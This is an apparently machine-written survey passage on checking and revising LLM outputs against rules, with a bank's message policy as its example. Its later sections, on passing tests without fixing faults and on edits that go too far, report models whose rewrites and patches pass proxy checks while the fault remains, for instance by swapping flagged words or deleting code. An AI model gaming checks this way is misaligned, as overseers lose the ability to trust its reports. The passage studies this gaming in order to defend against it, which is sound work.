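Disagreement can also expose a fault in the policy itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system for checking medical-device software requirements. It produces several logical versions of the same requirement and treats versions that are not equivalent as a sign that the wording is ambiguous. For the bank, such a test might reveal that nobody has decided whether a customer who bought more of the fund last year has to wait another three years. The policy's owner would have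 to decide that, since a better translator could not resolve it.

### AgentSpec rules

An agent's actions need less translation than prose. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing rules about such actions. Their first example covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
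end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here an agent's attempt to make a transfer. A trigger can also be a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of its task. The conditions follow `check`, and the exclamation mark means "not". If every condition is true, the agent has violated the rule and the system applies the enforcement. The bank's functions use the opposite convention and return True for a pass.

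There are four enforcement options:

- `stop` ends the agent's task.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as making a self-driving car keep a greater distance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it violated and has it plan a corrective action that still serves the user's request.

Self-examination corresponds to a model revision. Wang and colleagues report no separate result for it, so their figures measure how well the rules catch bad actions but not how well a model corrects itself.

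A rule's logic is exact, but the code that checks its conditions may not be. For example, someone has to write the code behind `is_to_family_member` so that it distinguishes the user's son Bob from a new colleague called Bob. One rule for agents that write programs checks for code that fetches a page from a site not on an approved list and then prints the content. Wang and colleagues say that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

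Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran Python code in response to 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They report that the agent tried to run code 422 times and that the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. Most of the unflagged programs belonged to two categories in which the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%, in line with the "over 90%" that they claim. On inspection, they judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

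The second agent controlled a robot arm. It completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules and none with them, while its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects that may get wet, prevented 96 risky scenarios. In the third test, a self-driving system obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken the law or got stuck.

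These results are good, but Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results cover only hazards they already knew about. The checks take one to three milliseconds per evaluation, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole run.

OpenAI's o1, the strongest model available to Wang and colleagues at the time, made translation errors when it wrote the rules instead. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. It turned an instruction not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. It also applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But they also give 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught,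 which would be the recall, so it is unclear how many hazards these rules missed.

### SOCpilot's fixed repairs

Rules about order are easiest to check on a finished plan. *SOCpilot* checks plans for responding to security incidents before a human analyst reads them. The evaluation used 200 real incidents from a financial company, and two models, gpt-5.2 and claude-sonnet-4-6, proposed a plan for each. A plan is a list drawn from five permitted actions, such as isolating a computer from the network or restoring it to service. Code can read this list directly, without a model to interpret it.

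The rules are typed, meaning each has a fixed set of fields. A mandatory rule requires an action when the incident matches a certain pattern. An ordering rule requires one action before another, such as collecting evidence before restoring a computer. An approval rule forbids an action unless the incident's record shows approval. The verifier repairs violations with fixed edits. It inserts missing actions and prerequisites, removes unapproved actions, and records each change.

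If a plan contains only "restore the computer", for example, the verifier first adds a step to collect evidence and then removes the restoration because it lacks approval. The analyst receives a plan containing only the step that the verifier added.

Each model made one set of plans with the rules in its prompt and one without. With the rules, the share of plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for gpt-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for claude-sonnet-4-6. Most of that rise came from unapproved restorations, which Claude proposed in 65 of 200 plans without the rules and in 173 with them. *SOCpilot* does not identify a cause. The plan format may exaggerate the problem, because a model limited to a list of five fixed actions cannot write "restore the computer once a supervisor approves".

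Across all 800 plans, the verifier removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) without reducing task recall, the share of the analysts' own actions that the model's plan also contained. These counts exactly match the numbers of restorations and isolations that the models proposed but the analysts' plans lacked. Removing such actions could hardly lower task recall, so the unchanged score is only weak evidence in the verifier's favor.

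A compliant plan is not necessarily a good one. The models omitted 515 administrator password resets that the analysts had carried out, and the verifier did not flag these omissions because no rule required a reset. Removing an unapproved action can also hide a sensible suggestion from the analyst. *SOCpilot* offers an alternative in which the verifier keeps the action and marks it for human approval. This left recall unchanged but kept many more actions that the analysts had not taken. For Claude's plans with the rules in the prompt, 67% of the actions matched the analysts' with this option, compared with 93% with removal.

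Only the two approval rules fired in the main run. No incident showed the pattern that triggers the mandatory rule, and no plan triggered the ordering rule, so the verifier never had to insert or reorder actions. A separate check with 14 actions and 18 candidate rules exercised insertion, including three ordering repairs in a single chain. This check shows that the repair code runs, but not how often real plans need these repairs or whether the repaired plans are better.

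## What the check tells the model, and how often revision succeeds

The loop needs only a pass or a fail to decide whether to release a message, but the model needs more than that to repair one. A violation report can contain the bare fact of failure, the text of the broken rule, the location of the fault, the offending words and the permitted alternatives. For the bank's draft, "Our bond fund gives a guaranteed return of 5%", the shortest report is a single line:

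```
This message failed checks A and B. Rewrite it.
```

A fuller report contains everything that the code and its programmer know:

```
Rule A: a message must not promise a return on an investment.
  Found: "guaranteed return" (words 6 and 7).
  Permitted: presenting the 5% as an aim ("aims to pay"), or leaving it out.
```

Rule B requires a message to carry the disclosure word for word. The check found no disclosure and told the model to add "The value of investments can fall as well as rise and you may get back less than you put in."

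Rule C: a message stays within 50 words, disclosure included.
  Passed. The disclosure takes 20 words, so keep the rest to 30.
```

The fuller report takes more programming. The function `check_A` returns only True or False, so it discards the words that it matched. A second function can keep them:

```
def found_A(text):
    match = re.search(PROMISE, text, re.IGNORECASE)
    return match and (match.start(), match.group())
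```

For the draft, this returns `(22, 'guaranteed return')`, which is the position of the first matching character, counting from zero, and the matching words.

The permitted alternatives are harder to produce. Code can work them out for rules B and C, because the missing text is the disclosure and the remaining room is 30 words (50 minus 20). It cannot derive an acceptable sentence from rule A's regular expression, so someone at the bank has to write that suggestion in advance.

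### Reports that name an acceptable answer

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, compared different failure reports on the same task. They generated 50 text adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. A model wrote a plan of at most four commands, and code ran the plan from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received a report and wrote a new one, with at most four calls per game, or a retry budget of three in the bank's terms. They ran this system, VeriHarness, with two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

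| Contents of the report | Games solved by Qwen, of 50 | Games solved by Llama, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and observed command | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed command and permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same three items as JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Most of the difference came from the retries, since the models solved only 6 to 11 games on their first call, regardless of the report. Including the permitted commands in the report accounted for the improvement, and the report's format had little effect. Compared with prose, JSON reduced the number of calls from 147 to 130 for Qwen and from 161 to 149 for Llama, but the models solved only one more game with it.

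One game shows why the list of commands helped so much. The model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The raw message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" (commands are numbered from zero). The fullest report added 12 commands that the game would accept then, including "take spork from type 4 chest". The model used that command in its next plan and won.

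The second row of the table doesn't show that location is useless. As the same example shows, the raw message already gave the number of the failed command, and every retry prompt included the rejected plan, so the model could work out the location and the command. In a message of several paragraphs, where the raw result is only "check A failed", giving the position of the offending words could save the model a search.

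Extra calls helped little without new information. On 15 of the games, raising the cap from four calls to eight did not change the results with the raw message, where Qwen won 4 games and Llama won 2. With the permitted commands, Qwen's wins rose from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

The model gets a report only if the check detects the fault. Ray and Goyal gave Qwen 15 programming tasks with one visible test each, and all 15 first answers passed their visible test. One of them failed the hidden tests, but the loop had already stopped, so the model never received a report on it.

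Handschuh and colleagues found a similar benefit when a model drafted rules in their own rule language and made a small punctuation mistake. The first repair request succeeded in 5 of 10 runs when the report was "expected ';'", and in 10 of 10 when the report included the fix, that a semicolon, not a comma, separates the items. Ten runs each is a small sample, but in a wider test with 36 drafts for 12 policies, including the fix also raised the number of repairs within two attempts, from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

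A solver can sometimes supply the missing information. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation. A solver compared each answer with the machine's safety requirements, and the model could revise a rejected answer up to five times. The conditions differed only in what the model received after a rejection:

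| Report after a rejected answer | Rejected answers that the model repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.1% |
| A general rejection message | 10.0% |
| The violated requirements | 59.4% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 97.1% |

A counterexample here is a state of the machine that satisfies every requirement but contradicts the model's answer. If the model answers that the alarm stays off, the counterexample might be a state in which the alarm is on. For a yes-or-no question, this nearly gives the model the right answer, which probably explains much of the rise from 59.4% to 97.1%. The low figures in the first two rows are unsurprising because the model ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so without new information it was unlikely to answer differently.

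Counterexamples do not always help. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) uses a model to propose loop invariants, statements that remain true each time a program repeats a loop. Adding counterexamples to the prompt did not improve the results and often made them worse, especially with smaller models. This is probably because a counterexample shows only one case in which a proposed invariant fails, and a great many other proposals would pass that case and still be wrong.

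All these tests come from games, formal rules or structured answers, where code can often determine an acceptable reply or come close to doing so. The findings should carry over well to an agent's actions. For example, if an agent proposes a refund to the wrong card, the report can give the only card the policy allows. The findings should also carry over to the bank's rules B and C. They are weaker evidence for rule A, because no list of acceptable sentences exists, and a suggestion such as "aims to pay" covers only the kinds of promise its writer thought of.

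### Rewriting text to follow ten instructions

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, worked with ordinary prose. They took 538 queries and attached ten instructions to each, such as "Answer with at least 50 words" or a ban on certain words. A Python function can check each instruction exactly. A model answered the query, and then one of several strategies, which they call Instruction Boosting, tried to improve the answer:

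- Detect and repair: a model judge lists the instructions that the draft breaks, and the model rewrites the draft once.
- Best of five: the model writes five rewrites, knowing only that the draft may break some instructions, and a judge picks the rewrite that seems to follow the most.
- Best of five with exact checks: the Python functions pick the rewrite instead of the judge.
- Map and reduce: the model writes a separate rewrite for each violation that the judge detects, and then merges them.

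The score is the share of instructions that the final text follows. Unrevised drafts from Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the five models tested, scored 0.88 with two instructions per query. The score fell to 0.66 with ten, partly because some instructions are hard to satisfy together. Best of five raised the score at ten instructions to 0.70 using the judge to select the text, and to 0.75 using the exact checks. Detect and repair used the least computing but raised the score less than best of five did. Map and reduce used much more computing for a small gain.

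The difference between 0.70 and 0.75 is a useful measure of what exact checks add, because only the method of choosing changed. Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge's errors. The judge was right about only 73% of the instructions, which is not much better than the 66% that approving everything would get right in the unrevised drafts.

Even 0.75 would be a poor result for the bank, because the average text would still break two or three of its ten instructions, and the bank's loop releases a message only when every check passes. But the test left out much of what the loop does. The model revised each draft only once and never received a violation report written by the exact checks, and in best of five it received no report at all.

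Elder and colleagues also added the judge's explanation of each violation to the prompt for detect and repair. They expected this to help, but it slightly reduced the gain, whereas in the games a longer report more than doubled the number of wins. The two additions contained different kinds of information. The list of commands in the games was always correct and gave the model information it could not have known. In the writing test, the prompt already contained the full text of each instruction that the judge had marked as broken, and an instruction like "Answer with at least 50 words" needs little explanation. The judge also made many mistakes, so some of its explanations must have described violations that did not exist. And an explanation of why a text fails may not include an example of what would pass. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but each is a reason to expect a judge's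 explanations to help less than a correct list of alternatives.

*NLPG* (2026) found similarly small gains when a model wrote the diagnoses. Qwen3-8B received the diagnoses along with its original responses to IFBench, a benchmark of text instructions that code can check. Two counts of failed instructions fell from 97 to 89 and from 91 to 84. In an audit, about 78% of the diagnoses referred to an instruction that the response had failed, so wrong diagnoses can explain only part of why the gains were small.

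The bank's report to the model should therefore contain what the code found, and a paragraph of commentary from a judge may not be worth adding. Rule D, on personal advice, is the exception because the bank has no useful check for it, so any report has to come from a judge or a person.

### Edit the draft or start again

Elder and colleagues compared their five rewrites with five new answers to the original query, using the same judge to choose from each set. The new answers cost slightly less but followed fewer instructions. This supports the usual design of the loop, in which the model edits the rejected text. In their repair prompt, they ask the model to make only necessary changes and not to break any instructions the draft already follows.

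*VerifiAgent* (2025), which presents a system for checking a model's reasoning, found the opposite in mathematics, logic and common-sense questions. A model did better when it used the feedback to write a new solution than when it edited the old one. More detailed feedback usually worked better for new solutions. For edits, detailed feedback helped in mathematics, but simpler feedback worked better in logic and common-sense questions.

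The difference probably comes from how much of the draft is worth keeping. A wrong step early in a calculation can make everything after it useless, but a message that lacks a disclosure may be fine otherwise. Elder and colleagues also generated their new answers without any feedback, so their test did not try the method that worked best in *VerifiAgent*. A bank message whose whole point is the guarantee, such as "Why worry? Your 5% is guaranteed", is more like the failed calculation, so it may be better to give the model the customer's question and the violation report and ask for a new reply.

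### How many failures each revision repairs

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) measured success after each round of revision. In its tasks, a model must write a program that meets a stated requirement, such as using a certain library or naming variables in a certain style. After a failure, the model receives the original task, its previous code and the text of the unmet requirement, but not the location of the problem or a suggested fix.

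The benchmark's measure is IFRepair@k, the share of tasks whose code meets all its requirements after k revisions. IFRepair@0 is therefore the success rate of the first drafts. The measure combines drafts that never needed repair with drafts that the model repaired. To find the share of remaining failures that revision k repairs, divide the gain by the share that was still failing:

(IFRepair@k − IFRepair@(k−1)) / (1 − IFRepair@(k−1))

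Applied to the published figures, this gives the repair rates in the table:

| Revisions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, IFRepair@k | Remaining failures repaired | GPT-4o, IFRepair@k | Remaining failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0% | | 62.1% | |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22% | 70.6% | 22% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 18% | 74.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 25% | 77.6% | 13% |
| 4 | 83.4% | 6% | 78.6% | 4% |

The rise from 63.0% to 83.4% took four rounds of revision. Each of the first three repaired only between an eighth and a quarter of the remaining failures, and the fourth repaired very few. Over all four rounds, Claude repaired 55% of its failed drafts and GPT-4o 44%. Claude's figure is close to the 59.4% that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved on the dialysis questions, where the check's report also contained only the text of the violated rules.

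Some of the programs counted as repaired may still be faulty. The benchmark uses code to check 16 of its 27 types of requirement, but relies on GPT-4-Turbo to judge the other 11, including readable code and efficient algorithms. If the judge sometimes approves a faulty program, each new attempt adds another chance of a false approval. Requirements on style and naming resemble some company writing rules, so the pattern of shrinking gains may well appear in policy prose too. The percentages are out of date because both models are more than a year old.

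### Exact reports on prose

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that dozens of papers on revision stress the quality of the feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested revision with perfect feedback. They gave 19 models three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each. Code checked every draft and reported all the remaining violations, and the model could revise up to eight times.

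The first kind of task required an exact number of words and certain words or phrases. The report gave the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The second required certain words, sometimes in set positions. The third required a set number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. The table shows how often eight of the models had met every requirement by the end, including cases where the first draft already did:

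| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence count with banned words or length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
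| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |

Average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model matters a great deal even when the report is complete and correct. Qwen3-8B, which repaired very little in *NLPG*, also did badly here, with 9.6% success on exact length and 35.4% on required words. Its poor results in *NLPG* may therefore be due as much to the model as to the diagnoses.

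A model's size and price don't reliably predict how well it revises. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, but it beat several much newer models at revising texts to an exact length. Jiang and colleagues also gave different models the same drafts to test whether good revisers had started from better texts. On a subset of 240 length tasks, Llama succeeded with 76.2% of its own drafts and 84.6% of Qwen3 14B's, while Qwen3 14B succeeded with 15.8% of its own. The bank could therefore use one model to write its messages and another to revise them, and it should test the reviser separately.

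Revisions often failed because the model made the edit inaccurately. Jiang and colleagues kept a draft fixed, varied the requested change in length and counted the words before and after a single revision. Some models changed the length too little, and some added words more accurately than they cut them. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change was zero for every request they tested between cutting ten words and adding twenty. A more detailed report would hardly help in such cases, since the request already gave the exact number of words to add or cut.

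Models also improved at different speeds on the three kinds of task. On exact length, several models were still improving in the later rounds. On required words, most of the gains came early, and many models then levelled off. Models usually completed the third kind of task after the first few revisions.

This test is the closest of these to the bank's messages, and its results are encouraging for rules B and C. The bank's word limit is much easier to meet than an exact count, because any length up to 50 words is allowed. The bank can expect a leading model, given a complete report, to fix nearly every fault of this kind within a few revisions.

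Jiang and colleagues' figures are not a guide to how often revision will remove a promise that breaks rule A. They used the same code to write the reports and score the results, which is reasonable when the code tests exactly what the instruction requires. Rule A has only a proxy check, which would accept changing "guaranteed return" to "a return you can count on" as a successful repair. A model told only to keep "guaranteed" away from "return" can follow that instruction and leave the promise in place. The bank can at least avoid encouraging this kind of repair by including the text of rule A in the report.

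## What a revision can break

A revised message can pass every check and still be worse than the draft. Suppose a customer asks what the bank's bond fund pays. The table shows four ways a revision of the answer can go wrong. The table omits the disclosure that each revised message also includes.

| Damage | Draft | Revision | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violation stays | "Our bond fund gives a guaranteed return of 5%." | "Our bond fund gives a return you can count on: 5%." | Passes |
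| A fact disappears | The same | "Our bond fund aims to pay a good return." | Passes |
| The revision breaks another rule | The same | "Our bond fund aims to return 5%, but this is a target and not a promise, and what you actually receive will depend on interest rates and on whether borrowers repay." | Fails, with 51 words including the disclosure |
| A false alarm spoils a compliant text | "Our bond fund aims to pay 5%, but returns are not guaranteed." | "Our bond fund aims to pay 5% and has steady returns." | Passes |

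Only the message that is too long fails the recheck, because the bank's code can check the word limit exactly. The code would not detect a new violation of rule D, such as "Our bond fund aims to pay 5%, so you should keep it until you retire."

A revision can also add a fact. The bank's model did this in the first example, when it changed "a guaranteed return of 5%" to "aims to pay 5% a year". The draft did not specify a period. If the fund pays 5% over a five-year term, the customer now expects about five times the actual return.

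In the last row, the model gets past the false alarm by removing an honest warning. It also makes up a claim about steady returns.

### Why the promise survives

If the prompt identifies only the words that failed the check, the model can replace them and leave the promise in the draft. This is more likely if the prompt also asks for only necessary changes, as Elder and colleagues' prompt did, because the promise is part of the draft's meaning.

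A formula from a story-writing system makes the problem easier to see. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, describe a system that writes long stories scene by scene and repairs scenes that contradict earlier ones. They define the ideal repair as the text y that gives the lowest value of

Dist(y, draft) + μ × V(y) + ν × Risk(y)

Dist measures how far the new text differs from the draft, V measures the remaining violations, and Risk measures how uncertain the wording is. The weights μ and ν set how much violations and uncertainty count relative to distance from the draft.

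To apply this to rule A, let Dist be the number of words added, deleted or replaced, let V be 1 if the check fails and 0 if it passes, and ignore Risk:

| Text | Dist | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our bond fund gives a guaranteed return of 5%." | 0 | 1 | μ |
| "Our bond fund gives a sure return of 5%." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Our bond fund aims to pay 5%." | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If μ is above 1, the best text by this formula is "a sure return of 5%", which is still a promise. Raising μ further changes nothing, because the check gives both revisions a V of 0. If V counted real violations, "a sure return" would get a penalty of 1 + μ, and the honest version would be the best text for any μ above 5. The fault is therefore in the check, not the weights, and a reviser that made perfect minimal edits would still keep the promise.

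Li and colleagues call the formula a design-level criterion and don't compute this minimum, which would require searching every possible text. Their system approximates it by selecting sentences to change, having a model rewrite them and verifying the scene again. It accepts a scene only when no blocking violation remains, whereas the formula would allow some violations in exchange for less rewriting. The risk term is approximated even more roughly. When the model does not report word probabilities, the system estimates uncertainty from how varied the vocabulary is and how dense the punctuation is.

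### Passing the test without fixing the fault

Researchers have measured this problem well in program repair, where a person can compare a model's patch with the developers' own. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) describes a manual review of 31 patches by GPT-4o for crashes in an operating system kernel. All 31 prevented the crash, but only ten followed the same logic as the developers' fix. Seven changed the right functions without properly addressing the cause, and 14 had little or nothing in common with the developers' fix. The absence of a crash is a proxy for a repaired bug, much as the absence of the phrase "guaranteed return" is a proxy for a message that makes no promise.

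Feedback from a check can widen the gap between passing it and solving the problem. Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, tested language models on 200 regression bugs, which are faults that a change introduces into software that used to work. They counted how many bugs received a patch that passed the tests, and how many of those patches were correct. The figures for GPT-4o, with the Java and Python bugs added together, are:

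| What the model received | Patches that passed the tests | Correct patches | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 60 | 19 | 32% |
| Several rounds of conversation with test feedback | 89 | 24 | 27% |
| The same conversation, plus the change that caused the bug | 107 | 39 | 36% |

The conversation produced 29 more passing patches but only five more correct ones. Showing the model the change that caused the bug produced another 15 correct patches. Information about what went wrong therefore helped more than the conversation did, which is another reason to put the text of rule A in the bank's violation report. These results are from GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one would presumably repair more of these bugs.

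This is *optimisation against a check*, in which the process selects any text that passes, even if it passes for the wrong reason. This can happen without any intent to cheat. If the bank's model produces genuine repairs and disguised promises at random, the loop will release both, because the check for rule A cannot distinguish them.

Deleting something is often the easiest way to pass a check. In one bug that Ho and colleagues examined, a function contained two errors. The model corrected one and deleted the block of code containing the other. The patch passed because the deleted block runs only when a certain file exists, and the tests never created that file.

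*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from car software. A task requires an event that starts a piece of software every 10 milliseconds. If the event breaks a rule, a model can remove the violation by deleting the event, but then the software no longer runs on schedule. The paper's system therefore tests every repair against the original task requirements as well as the general rules.

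The bank's policy has the same weakness. A reply consisting of "Thank you for your question" and the disclosure has 25 words and passes the checks for A, B and C. It also complies with all four written rules, because none of them requires the bank to answer the customer's question. If the bank wants replies to do that, it has to add the requirement and find a way to test it.

### Edits that go too far

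Ho and colleagues also studied why repairs failed. They took a sample of 59 failures from their best-performing setup and gave each one a single label:

| Cause of failure | Share | Failures, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of the bug | 44.07% | 26 |
| A wrong patch that passed weak tests | 23.73% | 14 |
| A fix that needed information the model did not have | 20.34% | 12 |
| Over-repair | 11.86% | 7 |

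*Over-repair* means changing much more than the fault requires and damaging correct code. In one example, the right fix was a single check that enough data remained before the program read a status code. The model added six such checks across four read operations. The patch passed the tests, even though one of the added checks could make the program skip reading a timestamp and then read part of it as the status, producing a wrong position record.

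The 11.86% figure is a share of failed repairs, not of all programs. It may understate how often the model changed too much, because a failure with both a wrong diagnosis and needless edits received only one label. The sample also excluded successful repairs, some of which had needless edits. For one bug, the model's correct patch also changed similar but unrelated code.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 16.38% for patches that passed weak tests, again as a share of faulty repairs. But a bank deciding whether to trust a pass needs to know what share of passing texts are wrong. In the setup that Ho and colleagues sampled, 68 of the 107 passing patches (64%) were wrong.

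An edit can also fix the reported violation but break a rule that the draft followed. In *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026) studied scripts in which a model calls paid services, for example to generate images for a video. They had a model repair eight real scripts that had failed a checker with a fixed set of rules. Seven passed after the first rewrite. The first rewrite of the eighth fixed violations of two rules but broke a third, which forbids starting parallel calls without a safeguard. Its second rewrite passed.

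One case in eight is too few to estimate a rate, but a system that reran only the failed checks would have accepted that first rewrite.

Their checker could also pass a script that the model had cut short, if the remaining code was valid. The repair loop therefore rejects any rewrite with fewer service calls than before. None of the eight final repairs dropped a call, though three of the scripts had no calls to drop. The bank could set a similar minimum for its messages, such as one sentence besides the disclosure, but "Thank you for your question" would meet it without answering the question.

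### Compliant texts after a false alarm

Measuring how often revision spoils a correct text requires knowing which texts were correct at the start. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) could measure this because its task had known answers. Four language models translated problems in logic, scheduling and planning into formal specifications, which other software then solved.

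One study compared two ways of repairing specifications, each with one round of revision. In the first, the model criticised its own specification and rewrote it. In the second, called DRAGO, rule-based code checked for faults, the model revised whatever the code flagged, and the system kept the revision only if it met certain conditions. Self-criticism broke 1,006 of the 8,559 specifications that had been correct (11.8%), while DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%).

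Self-criticism did the most harm on the planning problems, where it broke 254 correct specifications and repaired only 159 faulty ones. DRAGO repaired fewer (104) but broke only 12, for a net gain of 92 correct specifications.

DRAGO's rate of damage was low because it could reject revisions. Its code still flagged 42.6% of the correct specifications in the logic tests with two of the models, compared with 90.6% for self-criticism. But DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if it runs, retains the required structure and has fewer detected faults than the previous version. It also rejects certain suspicious changes, such as loosening a constraint to get a better result. These conditions stopped 94.6% of the rewrites that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

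The bank can't copy this completely. When DRAGO rejects a revision, it returns the earlier version, even if its own code had flagged that version. The bank's loop must not release a message that still fails a check. If the loop rejected a revision that replaced "returns are not guaranteed" with "has steady returns", the message would keep its warning but remain unresolved, and someone would have to deal with it. That is still better than sending the message without the warning.

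A refusal rule does not make up for a poor diagnosis, either. When Vaccarino and colleagues added the same acceptance conditions to self-criticism, accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points on average. DRAGO was another 7.1 points better. Their code also treats word matches as advisory, so they can't trigger a rewrite without other evidence. The bank's check for rule A is a word match. The bank could send matches near "not" or "never" to a model judge or a member of staff before ordering a rewrite. This would avoid damaging honest warnings without exempting every negated phrase.

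### Confining the edit

The simplest way to protect the rest of a message is to let the model write only the replacement words and have code insert them. The function `found_A` already returns the position of the match, so the bank needs two more lines:

```
start, words = found_A(draft)
revised = draft[:start] + new_words + draft[start + len(words):]
```

The model supplies only `new_words`, so nothing else in the text can change. If it supplies "target return", the result is "Our bond fund gives a target return of 5%", which is slightly awkward but no longer a promise. But it could also supply "reliable return", which would still be a promise. The edit limit keeps the 5% unchanged but doesn't ensure that the new words remove the promise.

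The flagged words may also be only part of the problem. Suppose the draft continues, "That is £50 on every £1,000." If the model edits only the first sentence, the second still states what the customer will receive. *ConWriter* allows changes to whole sentences, which gives the model more room but would have the same problem here.

*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that repairs mathematical models of planning problems. The system starts with the faulty part and keeps adding parts that must change with it until none are left. The language model may edit only those parts. A rule-based check then verifies that nothing else changed and that a list of protected content is identical to before. In one example, the language model had written 5B ≤ 2A where the problem required 5B ≥ 2A. The repair reversed the inequality in both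 the formula and the program and changed nothing else.

In tests by Wu and colleagues, across four ways of producing the first version, the system corrected between 16.6% and 36.9% of the wrong outputs and made between 0.6% and 1.0% of the right ones wrong. A language model does the main search for faults in this system, so these results suggest that a model's criticism need not cause as much damage as it did in the tests by Vaccarino and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differed. Wu and colleagues also scored outputs by their final answers, so they would not have counted damage that left the answer unchanged.

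The method depends on knowing which parts belong together. In a mathematical model, shared variables show this. No shared variable links "5%" with "£50 on every £1,000", so the bank would need a person or another language model to recognise that they belong together.

### Content to preserve

A preservation list names what a revision must keep. *ConWriter* gives its reviser such a list together with a list of forbidden changes. The bank can go further and have code enforce part of the list, for example by comparing the numbers in the two versions:

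```
def numbers(text): return sorted(re.findall(r"\d+(?:\.\d+)?%?", text))
def keeps_numbers(draft, revised): return numbers(draft) == numbers(revised)
```

This function catches the revision that lost the 5%, and it would also catch a change to 6%. It misses the added "a year" and would accept "up to 5%". It also fails any message that leaves the figure out, which the bank's fuller violation report allowed the model to do. The bank has to decide whether to allow that, and the answer may depend on whether the customer asked for the rate.

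Jiang, Pan and Wu tested how much protection comes from keeping a piece of text unchanged. Their *revision contract* applies when a script has stopped partway through, after some of its paid calls have succeeded. The model may edit anything except the completed calls. If a rewrite removes one of them or changes its wording, code rejects the new script before it runs. The aim is to avoid paying twice for the same image, or using an old image where the new script asks for a different one.

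They then asked a model to change a value that was defined elsewhere in the script and used by one of the frozen calls. In all 20 scripts, the wording of the call stayed the same and the rewrite passed the first test, although the call now requested something different. A second test compared the actual requests while the script was running and stopped all 20. Changing the words around a protected passage can therefore change what the passage means. For example, "Our bond fund used to pay 5%" keeps "5%" intact but changes the answer to the customer's question. Because they had told the model to make this edit, the result doesn't show how often a model would do so unprompted.

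This kind of protection can also block harmless edits. In one case, the model moved a completed call into a separate function without changing what the call did, and the contract rejected the script. Because of how the system identifies calls, it would have treated the moved call as new and paid for it again.

### Comparing the two versions

Code can detect some damage only by comparing the revision with the draft. *Post-SQLFix* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from database queries. A user asks for the district of the account linked to order 33333. The model's first query refers to a table that it has not included. Its revision adds the table but drops the condition that limits the search to order 33333. The new query runs without an error and returns the district of every account that has an order.

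The Post-SQLFix system breaks the original and revised queries into parts, such as tables, conditions and columns, and rejects a revision if a condition has disappeared without permission. It also records the violations that earlier revisions have fixed. Each new version must have fewer violations than the last and must not bring back any of the fixed ones.

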